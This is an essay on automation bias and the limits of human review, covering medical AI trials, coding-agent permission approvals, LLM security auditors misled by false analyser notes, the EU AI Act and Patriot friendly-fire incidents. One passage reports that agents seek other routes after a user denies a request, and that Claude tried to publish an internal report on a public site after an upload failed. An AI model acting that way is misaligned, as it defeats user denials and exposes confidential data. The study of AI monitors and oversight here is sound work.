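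This case also offers evidence of trust beyond the failure to check. One officer reported a buoy he had not seen, and explained that the GPS showed the ship on track, which indicates great confidence in the GPS. His explanation may be self-serving, since it shifts part of the blame for lying to his captain onto the GPS, but the rest of his conduct is consistent with it. The chief officer likewise said that the displays had made it unnecessary to confirm the first buoy.

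That confidence was reasonable as long as the receiver had a signal. The system had worked well for three and a half years, and GPS was more accurate than Loran-C. But the officers' trust lacked what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it did not fall when the system's capability dropped an hour into the voyage.

The NTSB found that the officers were "sailing the map display" and named their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what he knew. The accident is better seen as a well-documented illustration of automation bias than as confirmation of it, because the investigators used Mosier and Skitka's early papers to explain the crew's behaviour.

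### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can compare doctors' performance with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes an early example, a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which doctors read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Correct computer advice made the doctors more accurate than they were on their own, and wrong advice made them less accurate.

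In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed studies of automation bias and estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. People with little experience of a task, or little confidence in their own ability, were more prone to the bias. Inexperienced people also tended to gain the most from decision aids, so withholding the aids from them would not obviously help. The systems in these studies were much cruder than current AI, and the review is now mainly of historical interest.

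Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 participants assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced groups all got about 80 per cent of the assessments right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group got about 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced about 25 per cent and the very experienced about 45 per cent.

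In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

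Neither result shows by itself that the doctors would have done better alone. A doctor who gets a hard case wrong after bad advice might have got it wrong anyway, so the results need to be compared with the doctors' unaided performance on the same cases.

In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) cite an experiment by Kücking and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians benefited from correct AI recommendations but became less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. They also cite a 2026 review that found automation bias even among experienced clinicians, and report that wrong AI prompts in radiology and pathology have led doctors to reverse correct diagnoses. These reversals are stronger evidence of automation bias than a low score, because the doctors had already reached the right answer.

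Vaishya and Vaish suggest that experience matters because an experienced surgeon can compare the machine's recommendation with a judgement formed over years of practice, and so treat it as a second opinion. A trainee may have no such judgement and use the recommendation as the starting point. This is an argument in an editorial rather than a finding, but it fits the mammogram results. It would also explain why experience protects only partly, because even an experienced doctor has to form an independent opinion of each case, and seeing the machine's advice first makes it tempting to skip that step.

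### Machines, or advice in general?

The flight experiment compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no help, so Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings is stronger than the evidence supports. The students with the aid might have relied just as much on a fellow student who called out the events and made the same twelve mistakes.

People relax when they share a job with others. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it resembles the off-loading of responsibility associated with commission errors in the flight experiment.

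A direct test of whether people defer to machines in particular has to give them the same advice under different labels. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues had 265 doctors assess chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. The radiologists among them rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they still did worse when it was wrong. At least in this setting, the doctors deferred to advice in general, not specifically to machines.

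A harbour that installs a camera system needs to know whether the lookout will catch the system's mistakes. Whether the lookout would also have missed a colleague's mistakes matters less in practice, except to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by adding a second person. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who flew alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, so they were not dedicated checkers, but second reviewers in real workplaces usually have other work too.

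Some studies find little or no bias. In one, 36 people looked for financial fraud, first unaided and then with a system that highlighted the important information. Only those told that the system was 100 per cent reliable followed it systematically. They looked at half as many sources and took half as long, which was reasonable because the system really was that reliable. Those told that it was 90 or 80 per cent reliable, or told nothing about its reliability, mostly examined the evidence as before. Each group had only about nine people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result is very different from that of the flight experiment, where students who knew that the aid made mistakes followed most of them.

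In the hotel review experiment, too, people usually kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. They had answered before seeing the advice and had no other task. The students in the flight simulator got the aid's directive first, while keeping a circle on target with the other hand. Differences in the tasks and the people may explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that automation bias depends heavily on whether people have the time, and a reason, to form their own view before seeing the machine's.

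## How overtrust weakens approval, override and review

Organisations often tolerate a machine's mistakes because a person checks its work. The protection this gives depends on how many mistakes the person catches. Experiments on complacency and automation bias suggest that people can catch few of them, even when the evidence is on the screen.

### The arithmetic of a human check

The number of errors that get past a reviewer equals the number the machine makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. Suppose a benefits office uses a machine that decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of these errors lets 20 through. The office then buys a better machine that makes only 50 errors. The reviewer comes to trust it, reads the files less carefully and catches only 20 per cent of the errors. As a result, 40 claimants end up with a wrong decision,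 twice as many as before, even though the new machine makes a quarter as many errors.

The new machine reduces the number of errors the office misses only if the share the reviewer misses grows less than fourfold. Here that share grew eightfold, from 10 to 80 per cent. To keep the number of missed errors at 20, the reviewer would have had to catch 60 per cent of the new machine's errors.

A reviewer might check less often because the new machine makes an error once in 200 cases, whereas the old one made an error once in 50. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning, this is sensible because there is less to find. But if the office assumes that the reviewer still catches 90 per cent of errors, it will expect 5 to get through when 40 actually do.

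The catch rate can also fall without any change in the reviewer, so a fall does not prove overtrust. Suppose 150 of the old machine's 200 errors were obvious and 50 were subtle, and the reviewer caught all the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones, or 90 per cent overall. If the new machine makes only the 50 subtle errors, an equally careful reviewer again catches 30, and the catch rate falls to 60 per cent. Twenty errors get through, as many as before, because the new machine eliminated only errors that the reviewer would have caught.

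Reviewers also make errors. If the trusting reviewer wrongly overturns one in 500 of the new machine's 9,950 correct decisions, the review adds about 20 errors and removes only 10, so the office would make fewer errors without it.

### Approval becomes routine

The share of errors that people catch is hard to measure, because the total includes errors that nobody noticed. One solution is to plant errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test of people using a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In the mode tested, the agent asks for permission before it acts.

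A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

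The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may simply have been faster clickers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check. But users would have to catch dangerous commands several times more often than the testers did before approval gave much protection.

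In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of overtrust, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, so they evidently still exercise some judgement. They can judge a plan because they know what they want, but they may be less able to judge a line of code.

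*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine even though the file could contain any instructions. The researchers studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request had not told users enough to make an informed choice (some reports fell into both groups). Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about an agent's output can still approve it, and so satisfy rules that require only an approval.

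The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

People who do one kind of check carefully can still neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code does not reveal every bad action, since an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the code it delivers. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour, though one would expect people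 to exaggerate their care, if anything.

The Decoder reports figures from an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds. Interrupting also works only if somebody is watching and has time to act before the harm is done.

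### Override when skill has faded

Someone who notices that a machine is wrong still has to know what to do instead. The operators Bainbridge described were supposed to take over a process they no longer practised running. Vaishya and Vaish want trainee surgeons to show that they can recognise when a recommendation conflicts with what they find in the patient, explain why it may be wrong, and override it. A trainee who has only verified recommendations may fail at any of these steps.

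According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to reach the goal after a user denies a request. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but if the user objected to the purpose, one denial may not stop the agent. Something similar can happen after a technical failure. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. If a person had been reviewing the requests instead, they would have had to notice that the new one, although it looked different, would make an internal report public.

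The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out polyps. The system was then active on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

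That is a large drop for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but AI may not be the only cause. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly, though the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance or to a change in the patients.

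*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Given the margin of error, the true later figure could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a moderate loss is still possible. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. However, some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, and they had also had up to two years of extra practice.

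Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline is temporary and ends some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas, but had got used to having help and looked less hard on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. This is less alarming than a permanent loss of skill, but it is still a problem if a supervisor has to take over immediately.

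*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, claims more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Catching an agent's mistakes takes sustained attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. The paper argues that long use of AI systems weakens all three. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which supervisors approve poor work and, because developers train models on human feedback, their approvals teach later models to produce more of it.

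Much of the paper's evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people who check its output, and some consists of users' own accounts. The two roles overlap for agents, because the user is usually also the supervisor. Wu and colleagues found that many developers considered supervision mentally demanding even though agents had reduced their workload. This finding supports the claim about attention better than the claim about lasting decline, and the Norwegian trial is a reason not to assume lasting decline.

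### Silent alarms and second reviewers

People use an alarm to decide where to look and where they need not. Suppose the benefits office adds a program that flags 160 of the old machine's 200 errors and nothing else. A reviewer who opens only the flagged files cannot find the other 40 errors, however skilled the reviewer. It is reasonable to be reassured when a file isn't flagged, because the chance that it contains an error falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 250. But an alarm may also be silent because it is broken or badly set, as the depth alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was.

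Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through, because each reviewer may take less care when the other is there. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of 200 errors and misses 20. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would both miss only 1 per cent, or 2 errors. But if each catches only 60 per cent, they both miss 40 per cent of 40 per cent, or 32 errors. The pair does worse than the one careful reviewer whenever each catches less than about 68 per cent.

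Even this calculation assumes that one person's attention doesn't depend on what the other person decided. A reviewer who passes a file on because a colleague has signed it catches no errors. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students flying alone, which suggests that the effect is real, although their task was watching gauges rather than reviewing somebody's decisions. The master of the *Royal Majesty* was in effect a second reviewer too, and he took his officers' word about the buoys.

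Some developers now use another AI model to check an agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to allow or block each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over long sessions. A user who no longer sees permission requests is unlikely to catch the 116 it missed. The company reasonably recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves, but this leaves the most important cases to human review, which did so badly in the company's own test.

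AI checkers can also defer to other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models that audit code for security flaws with the help of static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. The researchers wrote an analyser that noted whether each risky operation had a safety check, then gave models the same code with different notes. Some notes were true, while others contained a false assurance that a missing check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

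False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and a model that looks for a supposedly missing check will find it in the code. Across seven further models, false assurances again affected verdicts more than false alarms did. The models could have checked either kind of note against the code.

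This resembles treating the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, because an all-clear ends the search that an alarm would have prompted. Presenting the analyser's findings as a checklist did not help either. In a small preliminary test, one model judged 10 of 30 pairs of code samples correctly without notes but only 5 or 6 with the checklist, because it then called more of the code safe. Liu and Gao also cite work by Shahriar and colleagues in which labels from an earlier automated analysis, such as "marked SAFE", influenced all eight models tested. A chain of AI checkers may therefore give less protection than the number of checkers suggests.

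Instructions to treat the notes with caution did not reliably solve the problem. The best of them worked on the original examples but failed on new ones. Having the model verify each note separately before giving a verdict recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and less for a second. The study covered only short pieces of C and C++ code, so the size of the effect may differ in other kinds of auditing.

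### Public offices

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to reject, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the decision instead of on the agency or the company that sold the system.

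In the benefits office, a minister might refuse to accept 200 wrong decisions but agree to 20, the number left if the reviewer catches the promised 90 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, 160 remain. Taken alone, the review is worth having because it still prevents 40 errors. But Green argues that without the promise of review, the office might never have adopted the machine. This argument is weaker if the old manual process was even worse, which the agency would have to measure. Green thinks an agency should justify using an algorithm, and present evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

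However, officials do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority. This *selective adherence* occurred with both kinds of adviser.

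The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither a preference for the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants unaffected by the scandal. The results also don't rule out excessive deference, because they show only that people, like the doctors reading chest X-rays, deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert.

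Selective adherence would do more harm than the average catch rate shows. If two groups are equally large, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of wrongful rejections in one and 40 per cent in the other catches 60 per cent on average, but misses three times as many in the second group. An algorithm with the same prejudice as its reviewer is especially dangerous, because the reviewer is least likely to question the decisions that most need checking.

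Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 people to select job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores. For some participants, the scores discriminated by ethnic background. About 60 per cent of these participants did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly, and those with more negative attitudes towards the disadvantaged group were more likely to miss it. But participants who saw biased scores also changed them more often than those who saw fair scores. People seem able to correct individual scores that look wrong without seeing the pattern behind them.

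Overriding an algorithm can introduce prejudice as well as remove it. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw the same risk score used their discretion differently depending on the defendant's race. The rules did not require them to record their reasons in a form an outsider could assess. The pattern became known only when economists analysed the sentences as a whole.

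### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

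Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate verification is important because a second check adds little if the person doing it relies on the first.

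None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

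Critics object that being aware of a bias doesn't protect people from it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness, and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead. The experiments give them some support. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the Pakistani doctors had all taken a course on AI, but wrong advice still led both groups into errors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about incidents probably didn't cause this, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but it doesn't seem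 to have made the developers more careful.

A defender of the Act can reply that awareness is only one item on the list. The article also requires a way to override and stop the system and, above all, that oversight can be effective. A company whose reviewers catch one dangerous command in seven would struggle to meet that standard, however well it had briefed them. Awareness may also help in some circumstances, if Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right about the Dutch civil servants.

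This is a good answer to the charge that the law relies on awareness alone, but much depends on how "effective" is interpreted. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could argue that a trained person with a stop button is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards detailing the Act's requirements should refer to the state of research on automation bias, and that both developers and users of AI systems should be accountable. Such a standard could require companies to plant known errors and report how many their reviewers catch, so that inspectors could check reviewers' performance as well as their training.

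## Air defence and other automated weapons

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, but American air and missile defences have their own rule requiring "positive human control". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Army's Patriot system for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that nobody has ever clearly defined this term, and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although the system had human supervisors both times.

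### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer keeps a running record of its position and movement, called a *track*. The computer compares the track with stored criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile, and the results appear as icons on the crew's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends out a coded radio signal called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A missing answer can mean that the aircraft is an enemy or that a friendly aircraft's equipment has failed.

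In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A crew that does nothing in automatic mode therefore lets the system fire.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode.

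### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the icon showed it coming straight at the battery. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough that a jet descending to land could meet them.

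The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the aircrew had no warning light for it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

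The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, perhaps counting from a later moment. The difference matters because the inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Unlike Skitka's students, this crew had no correct gauge in front of them. Waiting would have given them the contradictory information, but they were trained to engage early.

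### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor steers with its own seeker as it nears its target. With no missile to find, the seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

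NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the less specific official summary, according to which two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. If Hawley is right, the crews were watching a track that matched no real object and had not misidentified the jet. Two batteries reporting the same missile may also have looked like confirmation, although interference could have misled both.

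An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the Army's full reports are secret.

The standby rule was a sensible control measure, but it relied on one person remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in. Whatever the director thought of the track, the fatal mistake was misjudging how the system would respond to the order. The director erred in instructing the machine, like the couple who typed in the wrong ferry port.

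### Which errors were errors of trust

One way to tell errors of trust from other errors is to ask what a crew would have done with the same equipment and orders if it had known what the system could and could not do.

Such a crew would have known that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Army tests had shown this before the war, but Hawley found that the information was never included in crews' training. The crew would also have known that an unanswered IFF signal was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" and that training exercises had already revealed the problem.

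These weaknesses were more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If just 1% of those sorties had failed to answer the IFF signal, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights. Patriot made 11 engagements in all, and two of them mistakenly shot down aircraft. Someone about to fire needs to know that error rate, rather than the rate of one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 sorties, which makes the system seem very reliable.

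Even that figure overstates Patriot's reliability in the Tornado case, because all nine successes were against ballistic missiles. The only target Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a British jet. Trust earned against one kind of target apparently extended to another, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity.

A better-informed battery crew would therefore have had good reason to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, so overtrust was one of the causes. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the battery crew, and their rules allowed them to fire. There were also design errors (the broad criteria and the missing cockpit warning) and errors of planning and procedure (the missing codes and communications, and a return route that ignored where the batteries were). Correcting any of several of these errors might have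 saved the aircraft, even if the crew had trusted the system just as much.

The role of trust in the loss of the F/A-18 is less clear. A director who knew about false tracks might have questioned this one before giving any order, but remembering which mode the system was in would have been enough to prevent the loss.

The crews' training also provides evidence of overtrust, independent of their behaviour on those two nights. According to the British inquiry, the Army trained crews to trust the system. Hawley quotes Army investigators on a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and on training that consisted of "rote drills". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills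 in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. The people who wrote the doctrine may have overtrusted the system the most.

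Other crews may have come close to the same mistake. The Register (2004) quotes an account in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in on a crew shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each launch. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The decision did no harm only because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire at the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot had done very well against those missiles, with eight certain successes and one probable, so the Air Force was now treating it as less capable than it was at its main job.

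### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy has a similar system called Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services use their systems. Both systems can classify tracks, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes.

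The CSET report describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work together to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that doesn't answer.

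The contrast is real but less sharp than those labels suggest. The same Navy manual requires the crew to assume that a silent contact is an enemy if time is short. A rushed Aegis crew would therefore draw the same conclusion from a broken transponder as the Patriot crew did. Patriot crews could also have the final say. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

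The services differ in crew size as well as doctrine. An Aegis cruiser has a room of people watching the air picture, while Hawley describes a Patriot engagement as the work of two people in a van. The worst of these accidents happened to the Navy, and there are too few to tell how much of any difference in safety between the services comes from training.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data showed an airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship.

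The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats at the time. The crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. People who expect an attack may see one in ambiguous data, and the Navy's investigation suggested that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The crew would have had much less reason to fire if they had believed the altitude Aegis recorded for the aircraft. Unlike in the Patriot cases, more reliance on the machine would have helped. A general rule of doubting the display would not have protected the airliner, even though it would have saved the Tornado.

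It is less certain that the crew distrusted Aegis. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the accident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's output. But the crew could have rejected the altitude readings only if they had first taken them in. The display gave altitude as a number, and somebody had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have also suggested that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number. If so, a sailor who looked up the old number would have seen accurate readings for a different aircraft, which was descending, and trusted them.

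### Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov provided the best-known example of justified doubt. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system called Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered it.

The timing made an attack seem more plausible. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He knew that Oko was new and thought it still had faults. Ground-based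 radars, which worked independently of the satellites, did not confirm the launches.

The Patriot crew had few of Petrov's advantages. They had no second sensor to consult, and their system reported a single anti-radiation missile, which was a plausible attack, while Petrov's reported an implausible five nuclear missiles. Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to decide. He also had an engineer's knowledge of his system's weaknesses, while the Army had not told its crews about Patriot's. His duty was to report his judgement to others, and he was not defending himself against a missile that seemed about to hit him.

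Petrov gave his account years later, and said he had been far from certain. His success doesn't show that people in his position will usually get it right. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night, but would be useless in a real attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that people who ask for a "human in the loop" presumably imagine someone like Petrov, and considers the image too comforting. Asking what information and time the human will have would be more useful.

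### Experiments with missiles and aircraft

Accidents with military systems are too few and too varied to show how often people follow a wrong recommendation. In a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decisions, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, discusses her study of people redirecting simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. People decided faster when the computer recommended a missile than when it left more of the comparison to them, but they were also more likely to choose badly when the recommendation was wrong. Designers can't simply remove the recommendation, because speed is the main reason for giving a crew such an aid.

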